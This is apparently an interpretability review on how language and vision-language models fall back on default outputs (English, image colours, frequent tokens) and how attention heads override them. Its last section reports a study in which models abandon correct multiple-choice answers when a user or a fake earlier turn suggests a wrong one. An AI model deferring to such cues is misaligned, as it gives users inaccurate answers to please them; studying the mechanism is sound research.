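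English quotation-mark features have only a weak and mixed direct effect on the features for saying "large". Instead, they inhibit features that lower the score of the English word and raise the scores of its equivalents in other languages. The most strongly inhibited one favours Romance languages such as French. If English were purely a default, the features for other languages should stay off until French or Chinese text appeared, leaving nothing for an English prompt to inhibit. English seems to start with an advantage in Haiku but may still rely partly on a cue in the prompt.

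The language swap can't settle this because it replaced one cue with another, as did patching the whole gender signal in Models A and B. A better test would suppress the French features on the French prompt without activating any others in their place.

Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, found a related asymmetry in small models they trained and in Llama-3.2-1B. Each language has a few late-layer features that are active on most of its text, and the dominant language has fewer of them than the others. They also take this as a sign that English is the default output. But their interventions, like the one in Haiku, removed one language's features and added another's.

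### The logit lens

Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, had already found English words in Llama 2's intermediate layers while it was producing other languages. About 89.7 per cent of the model's training data was English and 0.13 per cent was Chinese. The team used the logit lens, which applies the unembedding matrix to the residual stream after an intermediate layer instead of the last one. This gives the prediction the model would make if it stopped at that layer. Ortu and colleagues used the same technique to follow "Apple" and "Google" through GPT-2.

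One prompt listed French words with their Chinese translations and ended with "fleur", which the model had to translate. The final layer gave the right Chinese character, but the lens decoded the middle layers as "flower". When the 80-layer version of Llama 2 translated into Chinese, the lens gave nearly equal probabilities to all tokens up to about layer 40. English then had the highest probability until about layer 70, when Chinese overtook it. The detour through English was less clear when the model only had to repeat a Chinese word, since the probabilities of the Chinese and English versions rose together.

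Wendler and colleagues propose that Llama 2's middle layers represent concepts, which lie closer to English words because the model was trained on so much English. They think it is too simple to say that the model translates the question into English, answers it and translates the answer back. The lens expresses every state as tokens and misses anything that doesn't affect the logits. In the middle layers, the states lined up only weakly with the tokens, so they probably contained a lot that the lens doesn't show. If the proposal is right, "flower" may be only the nearest available label for a concept that the model never translates into English.

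*Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (2025) gives English a larger role, arguing that models favour English representations whatever the input language. Lindsey and colleagues take a view closer to that of Wendler's team. They think that Haiku's middle layers use genuinely multilingual features, and that English is privileged mainly in how those features connect to the output.

A different lens gives some evidence that the English readings are more than a side effect of the method. *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Confusion in English-Centric Large Language Models* (2025) used the tuned lens, which applies a correction at each layer, trained to make the readings match the model's final output. Wendler and colleagues had avoided this lens because the correction could hide a detour through English. English still dominated the early and middle layers of Llama 3 8B. But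 a lens fitted mostly to English text might be biased towards English.

Neither lens shows whether the English-like state affects the output. Qian and Scherrer (2026) tested this in *Language Defaults Before Content* using activation patching in Gemma 3 4B. They chose sentences that the model translated well in one direction and badly in another, then copied the state at the end of the successful prompt into the unsuccessful run, one layer at a time. In six of their comparisons, the successful translation was into English and the unsuccessful one was into a different language.

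Copying a state from before layer 15 had little effect. At layer 16, most outputs switched to English, and their overlap with a reference English translation rose by 28.5 points. The gain was the same when the copied state came from an unrelated sentence. A state from the same sentence worked better only from layer 17 onward, which suggests that the content became available one layer after the signal for English. The model settled on a specific non-English language around layer 24. Qian and Scherrer found the same order in a Qwen model and a Llama model.

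The state at layer 16 therefore influences the output language independently of the sentence's meaning. This would be surprising if English appeared in the middle layers only because concepts lie near English words. Qian and Scherrer call the signal a default, but in these six comparisons it came from prompts that asked for English, so it could just be the instruction to translate into English.

### Removing the language signal

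A default should reappear when an override fails, and models' ordinary mistakes fit this prediction. *Language Drift in Multilingual Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) studied models that answer questions from retrieved documents. Their wrong-language answers were usually in English, even when neither the documents nor the requested language was English. In Llama 3 8B, the tuned lens showed English tokens still leading in the last few layers on these errors, whereas the requested language overtook English there on correct answers.

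Any prompt made of words is in some language, which makes it a less direct test of the default than a prompt with no language cue would be. *Neural FOXP2* (2026) measures the default by comparing the probabilities a model gives to English tokens and to another language's tokens in the first three steps of its output. English tokens were more probable than Hindi, Spanish, French or German tokens. This measurement doesn't show what produces the preference.

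Other researchers have altered the language signal inside the network. Srivastav (2026), in *Steering the Language Axis*, found a direction that separates English from Chinese and set each state's value along it to the average for the two languages. Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025), in *Language Arithmetics*, switched off neurons that are active mainly in one language. *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* (2025) describes switching off 1,000 neurons that move the model's states towards the output language. *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026) describes replacing the activations of neurons specific to Hindi in its native script with averages from English.

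| Study | Model | Input | Output after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Srivastav | Qwen 3.5-2B | Chinese | Share of Chinese characters falls from 89 to 18 per cent, with a strong shift to English |
| Srivastav | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | Chinese | Share of Chinese characters falls from 93 to 26 per cent, again with a shift to English |
| *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* | Llama-3.2-1B | Hindi | Often fluent English, sometimes another language such as Bengali |
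| *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* | Llama 3 8B | Various | Mostly gibberish, but sometimes English after Italian or Chinese after Japanese |
| Gurgurov and colleagues, English neurons off | Llama 3.1 8B | English | Spanish, French or Russian in a few cases, with some English remaining |
| Gurgurov and colleagues, English and French neurons off | Llama 3.1 8B | English | Mainly Russian, with some Italian, Spanish and Arabic |

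Srivastav's experiment comes closest to removing a cue without supplying another. The average came from equal numbers of English and Chinese sentences, so it shouldn't favour English by itself. But in Qwen, removing the direction from early or middle layers left the output in Chinese, perhaps because later layers could recover the language from the rest of the prompt. The output switched to English only when the direction was removed at the last layer. That layer is also fragile, and pushing the model along the same direction there made it repeat itself. A narrow lead for English at the first word could also turn a whole answer into English, because each new word becomes part of the context for the next.

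The Hindi experiment is weaker evidence, because values taken from English may act as an English cue. But those values don't explain the switches to Bengali, and the switch from Japanese to Chinese also counts against a single fallback language. *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* notes that the new language tended to be close to the original. The default language may therefore depend on the surrounding text, as the default pronoun may depend on the verb.

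When Gurgurov and colleagues switched off the English neurons, however, some answers stayed in English, as one would expect if English needs no cue. But they had found only 61 such neurons, compared with 269 for French and 1,492 for Tibetan, so they may not have removed much of the English signal. *LangFIR* (2026) reports a similar result for sparse-autoencoder features in the same model. Ablating two features for a language made the model worse at predicting text in that language, except for English, where performance barely changed.

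English may have few dedicated parts because it is the default. It may also share its parts with general concepts, as *LangFIR* suggests, in which case a search for parts that respond only to English would miss them. Both explanations could be true. If the preference for English is spread across shared parts, it would be hard to ablate without damaging everything else.

The results from Gurgurov and colleagues also suggest a ranking of languages. As they switched off more languages, the model moved on to others, ending with Thai, Vietnamese and Chinese after they had removed German, Russian and Arabic. The ranking was slightly different for Mistral-Nemo. In *Uncovering the Potential Risks in Unlearning* (2025), training Llama 3.1 to give certain English answers a lower probability had a comparable effect. The model tended to answer English questions in Spanish.

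### Whether the default follows the training data

If English is the default because it dominates the training data, a model trained mainly on Chinese should fall back to Chinese. None of these ablations clearly tests that. Qwen's developer, Alibaba, is a Chinese company, but this doesn't show that Qwen was trained mainly on Chinese. Srivastav's result therefore can't rule out an effect of the training mix.

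The logit lens gives indirect evidence that the mix of training languages matters. *Beyond English-Centric LLMs* (2024) compared Llama 2 with Swallow, a version trained further on Japanese, and with LLM-jp, which was trained on both English and Japanese. On Japanese tasks, Swallow's middle layers gave Japanese words a noticeable probability. In LLM-jp, English almost disappeared from these layers when the model repeated Japanese words or filled gaps in Japanese sentences. But Gurgurov and colleagues found English tokens in nearly all layers of Aya-Expanse, a model family designed for 23 languages, so broader language coverage doesn't necessarily remove English from the readings.

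Harrasse and colleagues trained models on five languages, with English making up between 20 and 90 per cent of the data, and another model with no English. In the 12-layer models, the middle layers developed features that several languages shared, even without English in the training data, so shared processing doesn't require English. As the proportion of English rose, the overlap between other languages' features and those for English increased from 77 to 84 per cent. Removing the language features from each of these models without adding any others would show whether the fallback language changes with the mix of languages in the training data.

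Even a clear result would concern only the output. A model's default output language may differ from the one its middle layers resemble. In Haiku, largely multilingual features compute the opposite of "small" but connect most directly to English words. In another example, *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026) applied the logit lens to Swallow and CAT-Thinking, another Japanese-adapted model, at the first word of their reasoning. The two models' readings were similar through most layers, but in the last few, Swallow's moved towards English and CAT-Thinking's moved away from it.

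## Images against stored knowledge in vision-language models

A vision-language model answers questions about pictures. An image encoder turns the picture into a series of vectors, and a language model processes these as tokens alongside the words of the question. A picture can therefore contradict what the model learned in training, much as the false statement about the iPhone did. If the picture shows a blue strawberry, a question about its colour has two candidate answers, "blue" from the image and "red" from memory.

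Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, argue that vision-language models answer from the image by default, and answer from memory only if a small group of attention heads intervenes. This is the same kind of claim that Bushnaq and colleagues made about "his", but Lietzow and colleagues' experiments test both the answer from the image and the answer from memory.

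### One picture, two questions

The team used 469 pictures from Visual-Counterfact, a dataset that Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Pixels Versus Priors*. Each picture shows an everyday object in an unlikely colour, with its texture and shading preserved. For each one, the model answers an image question (what colour is this strawberry here?) and a knowledge question (what colour is a strawberry usually?).

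All five models scored between 86 and 96 per cent on the image question, and on the knowledge question when the picture had its normal colours. When the strawberry was blue, accuracy on the knowledge question fell to between 17.7 and 55.7 per cent, because the models tended to name the colour in the picture. This fits the idea that the models answer from the image by default and return to that default when the override fails.

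For the rest of the study, Lietzow and colleagues kept only the pictures for which a model got both questions right. They also dropped two pictures whose old and new colours overlapped, leaving 467.

| Model | Accuracy on the knowledge question, recoloured picture | Pictures kept |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-VL 3B | 17.7% | 73 |
| Qwen-VL 7B | 55.7% | 212 |
| LLaVA-NeXT 7B | 21.7% | 80 |
| PaliGemma 3B | 32.4% | 121 |
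| PaliGemma 10B | 44.6% | 177 |

This selection ensures that there are two different answers to switch between. But it also limits the circuit analysis to cases where the supposed override succeeded, and excludes more than half of the pictures for every model.

### Copying activations between the questions

The team ran each model on both questions with the same recoloured picture, then copied activations from one run into the other. They did this only at the last token, where the model produces its answer. They measured the effect with a restoration score:

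restoration = (patched − target) / (source − target)

Each term is the logit for the usual colour minus the logit for the colour in the picture. The source run supplies the activation, the target run receives it, and "patched" is the target run after the change. A score of 0 means the change had no effect, and 1 means it moved the target's logit difference all the way to the source's.

For example, suppose that the score for "red" minus the score for "blue" is −4 on the image question and +3 on the knowledge question. Copying one head's output from the first run into the second lowers the difference from +3 to −0.5. The restoration score is (−0.5 − 3) / (−4 − 3), or 0.5. "Blue" now outscores "red", so the change also counts towards the flip rate, the share of pictures for which an intervention changes the model's top answer.

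When the researchers copied the whole residual stream from the image question into the knowledge question, the flip rate reached 50 per cent at an earlier layer than when they copied it in the opposite direction. The gap was 3 layers in Qwen-VL 7B and 19 in LLaVA-NeXT. They take this as a sign that visual information arrives first and stored knowledge requires further computation.

The logit lens suggests a different order. Golovanevsky and colleagues used it on three models, including LLaVA-NeXT, and found that predictions at first reflected stored knowledge and shifted towards the image in the middle to late layers. Unlike patching, which shows what the remaining layers do with a state, the lens shows which answer the state most resembles. Neither method by itself shows which answer is the default.

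Next, the team patched each head separately and plotted its restoration scores in the two directions. They classified the outliers as promoting heads, which move the answer towards the source run, or suppressing heads, which move it away. Together these make up 2.5 to 4.8 per cent of each model's heads, and the promoting heads, which matter much more, make up 1.6 to 3.8 per cent.

The paper reports flip rates of 26.9 to 74.0 per cent when a single head's output is copied from the image question into the knowledge question, but at most 2.6 per cent for the reverse. It describes the heads as sufficient to restore answers from memory, which seems to be a mistake, because the direction that worked restores the image's answer. The results suggest that an answer from memory needs several heads at once, so changing one head can disrupt the answer, but copying in one head isn't enough to produce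 it. The paper doesn't report copying the whole group from the knowledge question into the image question, which would test whether the heads are sufficient together.

### Removing the heads

The main experiment sets the outputs of all the promoting heads to zero at the last token. Here a flip counts only if the competing colour becomes the top answer, so incoherent answers don't add to the rate. The first two numeric columns below show the results.

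The last two columns come from a second selection of heads, which the team used as a robustness check. This time they kept the question fixed and compared the recoloured picture with the original, which should pick out heads that carry information about the colour in the image.

| Model | Heads chosen by varying the question: knowledge answers flipped | Image answers flipped | Heads chosen by varying the picture: knowledge answers flipped | Image answers flipped |
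|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-VL 3B | 84.9% | 1.4% | 1.4% | 40.6% |
| Qwen-VL 7B | 68.4% | 2.4% | 0.5% | 9.0% |
| LLaVA-NeXT 7B | 75.0% | 7.5% | 3.8% | 32.1% |
| PaliGemma 3B | 95.9% | 0.8% | 35.7% | 17.4% |
| PaliGemma 10B | 88.7% | 1.7% | 25.7% | 1.8% |

In the first pair of columns, removing the heads left nearly all the image answers intact but changed the knowledge answers to the colour in the picture. This is already better evidence than a one-way ablation testing only the knowledge question, which could not rule out that the heads were necessary for naming any colour.

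That asymmetry alone doesn't establish a default. Symmetric competition would give the same result, because the picture would still supply "blue". A more informative test would remove the heads that support the image's answer. The pronoun study lacked this kind of test.

The second selection comes close to that test, with mixed results. In the Qwen and LLaVA models, the heads chosen by varying the picture mattered more for image answers than for knowledge answers, as expected if two pathways compete. In both PaliGemma models, even these heads mattered more for knowledge answers. In every model, removing them flipped far fewer image answers than removing the first group flipped knowledge answers. Lietzow and colleagues conclude that answers from the image are more robust, which seems right, but it is less certain that they are robust because they are the default.

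One alternative explanation is that many heads can each carry the colour from the picture to the last token, so no small group is necessary, whichever answer is the default. Another is that the knowledge answers started with a smaller logit difference. The models often failed the knowledge question, so a small disturbance may have been enough to reverse even their correct answers. Reporting the logit differences before and after the group ablation would help to separate these explanations.

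Zero may also be the wrong replacement value. If zeroing heads generally favoured the colour in the picture, it would flip knowledge answers and leave image answers alone, which is what happened in the main experiment. This is unlikely to fully explain the results for the Qwen and LLaVA models, because zeroing the different group of heads from the second selection had the opposite effect. Repeating the ablation with values from other prompts would be a stronger check.

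The choice of heads is stable. Repeating the first selection on four fifths of the pictures at a time gave exactly the same promoting heads in 19 of 25 runs. Repeating it on different images, from a collection of implausible scenes called WHOOPS!, gave most of the same heads. One scene shows a snowplow clearing sand, and the model should answer "sand" or "snow" depending on the question. Removing the promoting heads identified on these scenes flipped 38.1 to 59.3 per cent of knowledge answers and 3.7 to 14.3 per cent of image answers.

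The circuit therefore isn't specific to colour, although each model had only 17 to 33 usable scenes and the difference wasn't statistically significant in LLaVA-NeXT. But these scenes also paired a question about what is generally true with one about what the image shows. The heads could belong to a general mechanism for following the instruction in the question, which would make finding them again unsurprising.

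### Routing heads and writing heads

Lietzow and colleagues divide the heads they found into routing heads, which change what information reaches the end of the prompt, and writing heads, which put the answer itself into the residual stream. To tell them apart, the team took the difference between a head's outputs on the two questions and projected it onto the vocabulary. For a few late heads in each model, the colour in the picture was among the 20 highest-scoring tokens more than 80 per cent of the time. For most other heads, the colour almost never ranked that high, so they must influence the answer indirectly.

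In the Qwen and LLaVA models, the heads do this partly by moving their attention. The share of attention on the image was on average 0.19 to 0.24 higher for the image question than for the knowledge question. In PaliGemma the share barely changed. The heads gave the image between half and nine tenths of their attention for both questions, but they read different information from it. This may be because PaliGemma lets the image tokens attend to the question, so the same part of the picture can have a different representation for each question. In a model where the image comes first and its tokens can't attend to the question, a head has to attend to different tokens to get different information.

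The projection doesn't show how the writing heads override the image's answer. A difference that points towards "blue" could mean that a head raises "red" on the knowledge question, or that it only stops raising "blue". The ablation shows that the heads as a group favour "red" over "blue" on that question, but it doesn't show whether they raise "red" or lower "blue" either.

The routing heads respond to an instruction about which source to use, so they behave more like a gate than like the femaleness signal in the pronoun study. If the gate selects the image unless the question specifies another source, the image is the default source, and "blue" is the default answer only because the picture is blue.

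### What the model says without an instruction

Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *When Seeing Overrides Knowing*, study the same conflict but use the opposite labels: they describe the answer from memory as the default and the image as the override. They gave models the sentence "The wolf is howling at the", with or without a picture of a wolf howling at the sun. Without the picture, LLaVA-NeXT gave "moon" a probability of 78 per cent. With it, "moon" fell to 17 per cent and "sun" rose to 26 per cent.

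Both descriptions are correct because each depends on removing a different cue. Removing the picture leaves "moon", and disabling the heads that respond to "usually" leaves "blue". The iPhone prompt had the same ambiguity, since the stored fact was a default only if the word "iPhone" counted as part of the frame. Lietzow and colleagues treat the picture as part of the frame, so their claim is about what a model does when given a picture.

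Ortu and colleagues also found heads that favoured the answer from memory and heads that favoured the one in the image, and picked 20 of each. When they strengthened the memory heads' attention to the source they favoured and weakened the image heads' attention to theirs, the share of answers from memory in LLaVA-NeXT rose from 27 to 74 per cent. The reverse change lowered it to 16 per cent. Because they changed both groups together, the result can't show whether the model would still give either answer without the heads that favour it.

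A better test of the default would keep the picture but use a question that doesn't mention a source. Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026) came close to this in *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*. They asked ten models what colour the object was, using 493 recoloured pictures from Visual-Counterfact. At the final layer, the colour in the picture outscored the usual one in 58 to 96 per cent of cases, depending on the model. This supports an image default for colour, though the test isn't perfectly neutral, because a question about "the banana" directs the model to the banana in the picture.

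In the remaining 4 to 42 per cent of cases, the models named the object's usual colour although nothing in the question asked for it. Their states still encoded the colour in the picture. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues trained simple classifiers to read it from those states, and the classifiers did equally well whether the model went on to name that colour or the usual one. The gap between the two answers' logits at the final layer did predict success across the seven smaller models.

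Their patching results also suggest that an intervention at the last token alone may miss much of the pathway that supports the image's answer. They copied states from a run with the normal picture into a run with the recoloured one, at the layer where the image's answer normally becomes the stronger one. Copying the state at the last token changed the answer to the usual colour in at most 1 per cent of cases, but copying the states at every token did so in 60 to 84 per cent. The image tokens accounted for most or all of this effect. Apparently, the later layers can still retrieve the colour from the picture at that depth.

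### Five-legged horses

Counting gives very different results from colour. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) tested five leading models of the time, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, on pictures of familiar things with a small alteration, such as an animal with an extra leg or a three-striped shoe logo with a fourth stripe. Average accuracy on the altered pictures was 17.05 per cent, and 75.70 per cent of the answers would have been right for the normal version. On mammals with five legs, accuracy was 2.5 per cent.

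Some of these errors could be miscounting. Most of the alterations add or remove one element, so a model that miscounts by one will often give the familiar number. The perfect scores on unaltered pictures don't rule this out, because a model can say that a horse has four legs without counting them. But two other results suggest that the models answer from memory. Writing the subject's name on the picture lowered accuracy by another 2 to 6 points, and removing the background raised it by 21.09 points, perhaps because the background had helped the model recognise the subject.

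The extra leg seems to reach the language model. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing or Knowing?*, trained an image generator to redraw pictures from the final-layer image tokens of three small models. They trained it only on normal pictures so that it would not learn to add extra legs. Human judges found the altered number of legs in 93.4 to 97.8 per cent of the redrawn pictures, although the models scored near zero on these questions. This shows that the image tokens contain the evidence, but the generator may be able to use information that the language model can't turn into a count.

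Li and colleagues also give an example of one model making both kinds of error. When told to consider only the image, it said that a five-legged horse had four legs. When told to ignore the image, it said that a watermelon's rind was red, as in the picture, instead of green. A single default source would be hard to reconcile with both errors. The sum from the earlier sections may explain them more simply, because colour is easy to read from a picture and contributes strongly to the image's answer, while an extra leg contributes too weakly to outweigh the well-known number of legs. No one has yet repeated the head ablations of Lietzow and colleagues on counting questions, which would show whether the answer from memory needs the same heads when the model gives it unprompted.

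The effect of model size also varies. *Bigger Is Not Better* reports that, across six model families and three benchmarks, larger models relied more on memory when they should have used the image. On colour, Nooralahzadeh and colleagues found that a larger version of InternVL2 favoured the image 87 per cent of the time, compared with 58 per cent for a smaller one. The larger Qwen-VL and PaliGemma models were also better at answering the knowledge question from memory. For colour, then, larger models seem better at using the source the question asks for, rather than simply favouring one source.

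### When the contradiction is in the text

A model that usually favors an image over its stored knowledge can still favor written text over the image. *Mechanistic Analysis and Inference-Time Control of Modality Conflict in VLMs* tested models on images paired with written statements that contradicted them. Qwen2.5-VL followed the image 80.7 per cent of the time, but LLaVA-v1.6 (also called LLaVA-NeXT) did so only 9.2 per cent of the time. At least in LLaVA, "vision by default" therefore means that images usually override stored knowledge, not that the model has a general preference for images.

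Showing a model a picture of a subject instead of naming it can even make the model more likely to give its stored answer when the prompt contradicts it. In *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress*, Paraselli, Hua and Pavlick (2026) gave models a false statement about a famous building, artwork or person, then asked a question that either named the subject or showed it. They kept only facts that the models could recall both ways when nothing contradicted them. Asked which country a building was in, Gemma 3 12B gave the stored answer 2.2 per cent of the time when the building was named and 83.0 per cent of the time when it was shown. The gap was smaller for most other questions and models, and Gemma 3 27B showed little sign of it.

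Here recalling the fact is the default, and the false statement has to override it. MLPs in the early and middle layers add stored facts to the subject's tokens. Paraselli and colleagues stopped those tokens from attending to the false statement, which made the stored answer much more likely when the question named the subject. When they also held the MLPs' outputs at their usual values, most of the increase disappeared. The false statement must therefore work largely by weakening what the MLPs retrieve, before any answer reaches the output.

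When the model was shown a picture of the building instead of its name, blocking attention to the statement made little difference. The researchers attribute this to the model needing more layers to recognise a building from an image than from its name, so the suppression comes too late.

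## Why training would produce defaults, and whether the same circuits recur

Several of the defaults reported so far, such as "he" and English, are common in training text. A model can learn a frequent continuation without using the context, but it needs working attention heads to learn when that continuation is wrong. This may explain why models come to predict such outputs first and correct them later.

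### What reduces the loss first

Training lowers a model's loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. An untrained GPT-2 gives each of its 50,257 tokens about the same probability, so its loss is about ln 50,257, or 10.8. The easiest improvement is to raise the scores of tokens that are common regardless of context. The model can then raise the scores of tokens that often follow the current one. Neither step requires attention. A cue several words back helps only once an attention head attends to it and later weights use what the head copies to raise the score of the right token. Until one of these parts works, the other gets little useful signal from training.

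Suppose that 75 per cent of sentences continue with "his" and the rest with "her", and that the model can't yet use any cue to tell them apart. Its loss is lowest when the logit for "his" is ln 3, or about 1.1, higher than the logit for "her". Each sentence with "her" then produces a gradient three times as large as a sentence with "his", because the model gave the wrong pronoun a probability of 0.75 instead of 0.25.

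In total, training pushes the model towards learning a male cue as strongly as a female one, because sentences with "his" are three times as common as sentences with "her". If every sentence contained a clear cue, the model could learn both, and the early default would soon be small compared with them. A default is more likely to last if many sentences have no cue, since the model then has no other basis for its prediction. It may also last if the exceptions are easier to detect, for example if female nouns form a fairly compact group while "his" follows a wide variety of words.

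The learning argument therefore explains why a default appears early better than why it persists. Yao and colleagues' models favoured singular verbs before they learned agreement, as the argument predicts, but the early preference for the repeated name reported in *Copying Before Suppression* later disappeared.

### Global statistics before context

In *Birth of a Transformer*, Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues (2023) built a task that separates the two kinds of learning. They generated sequences by usually choosing each character according to how often it follows the previous one in Shakespeare. In each sequence, however, a few trigger characters were each always followed by a specific character chosen for that sequence alone. A model could learn the Shakespeare frequencies once and store them, but it had to find each trigger's successor in the context.

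A one-layer transformer predicted these successors with about 55 per cent accuracy after their first appearance. A two-layer transformer reached over 99 per cent when the triggers were the same in every sequence and 95 per cent when they varied. It used an induction head, which continues a repeated pattern. A head in the first layer marks each position with the preceding character. The induction head, in the second layer, finds an earlier position marked with the current character and copies the character there.

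The team then trained a simplified version in which they could follow each weight matrix. It learned the global frequencies first and formed the induction head later. The head's parts developed in order, starting near the output. The matrix that turns a copied character into a prediction could learn while attention was still spread evenly over the sequence, because the right character was always somewhere in the context. The matrices that direct attention learned nothing until that output matrix had started to work.

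This setup need not produce a lasting default. With fixed triggers, the feed-forward layer (MLP) could leave the trigger characters out of its stored frequencies, and the induction head would have nothing to override. With varying triggers, any character might need its ordinary successor in one sequence and a special one in another. Bietti and colleagues found that the model then usually followed the context, but tended to follow the global frequencies when the copied character was already among their top predictions.

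Models can also learn simple statistics first when they have to compute all the statistics from the context. *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* (2024) trained attention-only transformers to estimate from each sequence how likely a token was given the two before it. The models first used the frequencies of single tokens, then of pairs and finally of triples, with long plateaus and sudden improvements between stages. So the order in which models learn patterns may depend as much on how simple a pattern is as on how often it occurs.

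### A default in the feed-forward layers

In *Distributional Associations vs In-Context Reasoning*, Chen, Bruna and Bietti (2024) made the default and the correction compete directly. They changed the task from Bietti's earlier work so that a trigger was followed by the sequence's own answer only half the time, and otherwise by one generic token that was the same in every sequence. The generic token stands in for a word like "the", which can follow "to" in almost any sentence.

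The two-layer model learned to predict the generic token within very few steps and the sequence's own answer later. By the end of training, it gave the generic token a probability of about 0.5, matching the data. When the researchers removed the second feed-forward layer, the probability of the sequence's own answer rose to about 0.98. That layer had stored the generic token as the default, while attention ignored earlier appearances of that token and supplied the sequence's own answer.

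Their theory explains this division by looking at the first step of training in a smaller model with one linear feed-forward layer and one attention layer. They calculate how far each layer raises the generic token's logit above the highest of the others:

feed-forward margin ≈ η_f × α

attention margin ≈ η_v × α / N

α is the share of triggers followed by the generic token, N is the number of ordinary tokens, and each η is a learning rate. Each margin also has a random error that shrinks as the number of training sequences grows. The number of sequences the feed-forward layer needs to get a clear signal barely depends on N. The attention layer needs a number roughly proportional to N, because its input mixes the trigger with everything else in the sequence. A second result is that once the feed-forward layer has learned the generic token, the next update to attention favours places where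 a trigger precedes the right answer.

These proofs cover only the first updates to a very simple model. The same paper also shows that a default can be stored outside a feed-forward layer. In a model trained without one, attention stored the generic token in a small, separable part of one of its matrices.

Pythia-1B, a language model trained on ordinary text, learned in a similar order. On the IOI sentences about Mary and John, it consistently predicted "the" from about step 10 to step 1,000 of training. After about step 2,000, it began to favour the right name over both "the" and the repeated name. GPT-2 small's top four predictions for one such sentence are "Mary", "them", "the" and "John". The IOI circuit has no default name, but the right name may still have to override a default such as "the".

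Chen and colleagues tested this by weakening the supposed default. They applied a method called LASER, which replaces a weight matrix with an approximation that keeps only its strongest directions, to Pythia-1B's feed-forward weights. After "Madrid is located in", the probability of "the" fell from 0.499 to 0.027, and the probability of "Spain" rose from 0.079 to 0.300. On the IOI sentences at step 14,000, the right name went from 2.3 to 12.3 times as probable as "the".

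This is good evidence that the generic word and the specific answer depend on partly separate weights. But LASER removes more than defaults. On a set of school mathematics problems, it lowered Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 56.0 to 53.8 per cent when the prompt contained eight worked examples, though it raised accuracy from 44.7 to 46.1 per cent when the prompt contained one. The opposite test would be to disable the heads that retrieve "Spain" and check whether "the" becomes more likely.

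### Neurons that adjust for token frequency

The most general default is the overall frequency of each token, which models fall back on when they are uncertain. To find the neurons that adjust this default, Stolfo and colleagues took the final-layer neurons in a 410-million-parameter Pythia model one at a time and replaced each neuron's activation with its average. They repeated each test while holding the logits fixed along the direction that corresponds to token frequency. If a neuron works through that direction, much of its effect should disappear in the second test. They found such neurons in this model and in Pythia-1B and GPT-2 small.

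One of these neurons suppresses common words and promotes rare ones, yet when it is more active, the model's output moves closer to the overall token frequencies. Stolfo and colleagues infer that the model, on average, predicts common words more often than their frequency justifies, and that this neuron corrects the excess.

A model can favor common words by default without having a component that adds this preference when the context is uninformative. The preference may come from many parts of the network, with a few neurons adjusting its strength. These neurons act on the whole vocabulary, so they can't by themselves explain why "his" might be the default after "lost" but not after another verb.

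### The same heads in another task

Different models learn from similar text, so the learning argument predicts that they will often develop the same defaults, but not that they will use the same circuits. Calling a default-and-override mechanism "general" can mean that one model uses the same components for several tasks, that different components carry out the same algorithm, or only that the behaviour has the same asymmetry.

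*Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) found strong evidence that tasks share components in GPT-2 Medium. It compared IOI with a task that describes three objects, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and asks for the colour of one. Both tasks require the model to choose one of several words in the prompt and copy it. Of the 32 attention heads that mattered most for either task, 25 (78 per cent) were common to both.

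The two tasks differed mainly in how the model chose the word to copy. On IOI, inhibition heads steered the copying heads away from the repeated name. On the colour task, three other heads took information from the question and steered the copying heads towards the right object. The inhibition heads were still active, but they attended to all three colours and slightly hurt performance. The model always named one of the three colours, but only 49.6 per cent of its answers were right.

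The researchers then forced four heads to attend only to the two wrong colours. Three were inhibition heads, and the fourth lowers the score of whatever it attends to. Accuracy rose to 93.7 per cent with no new errors, and the copying heads paid less attention to the wrong colours, as expected from the IOI circuit. This shows that the later heads respond to suppression in the same way on both tasks, but not that the model could have identified the wrong colours itself, because the researchers specified them.

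Circuits for different tasks don't always overlap. Merullo and colleagues note that GPT-2 small's circuit for predicting a year later than a given one shares essentially no heads with its IOI circuit.

### Many cues and a few shared heads

*Many Biases, One Circuit* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) studies an override that appears in many models. A model answers a multiple-choice question correctly on its own but switches to a wrong option when the prompt contains a cue such as "I think the answer is B." The uncued answer is the default partly by definition, because the main tests use only questions that the model answers correctly without the cue.

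The study covers six model families and training recipes, from 0.5 to 70 billion parameters: Gemma-2, Llama-3.1, Qwen-2.5, OLMo-2, Mistral/Zephyr and Tulu-3. It uses four main types of cue:

- a user's suggestion of a wrong answer
- a fake earlier answer attributed to the model
- an irrelevant fact about a wrong option
- an earlier example in which the same question has a wrong label

The researchers replaced each head's output at the end of the prompt with its output on the same question without the cue, which removes the cue without supplying a rival one. They ranked the heads by how many switched answers each replacement restored, then replaced the top eight together on other questions. They also repeated the selection without one cue type and tested the chosen heads on that type.

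| Model | Switched answers restored, all four cue types | Restored on a cue type left out of the selection |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 92% | 81–98% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 85% | Not tested |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69% | 60–75% |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 44% | Not tested |

In the first three models, random sets of eight heads restored at most 8 per cent. The Llama figure in the first column may be slightly too high, because a fifth of its test cases were also used to select the heads. The last column is the better evidence that the cue types share heads, because eight heads chosen for all four types could have been a collection of separate mechanisms. In Qwen-2.5-14B, the effect is spread over more heads.

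Gupta and colleagues divide the heads into readers, which attend mostly to the letter of the suggested option, and writers, which strongly affect the answer but usually attend elsewhere. Readers may pass the cue to writers, as the names suggest, but the evidence for this is limited. The letter also appears among the options, so a head may attend to it because the model is already about to choose that option.

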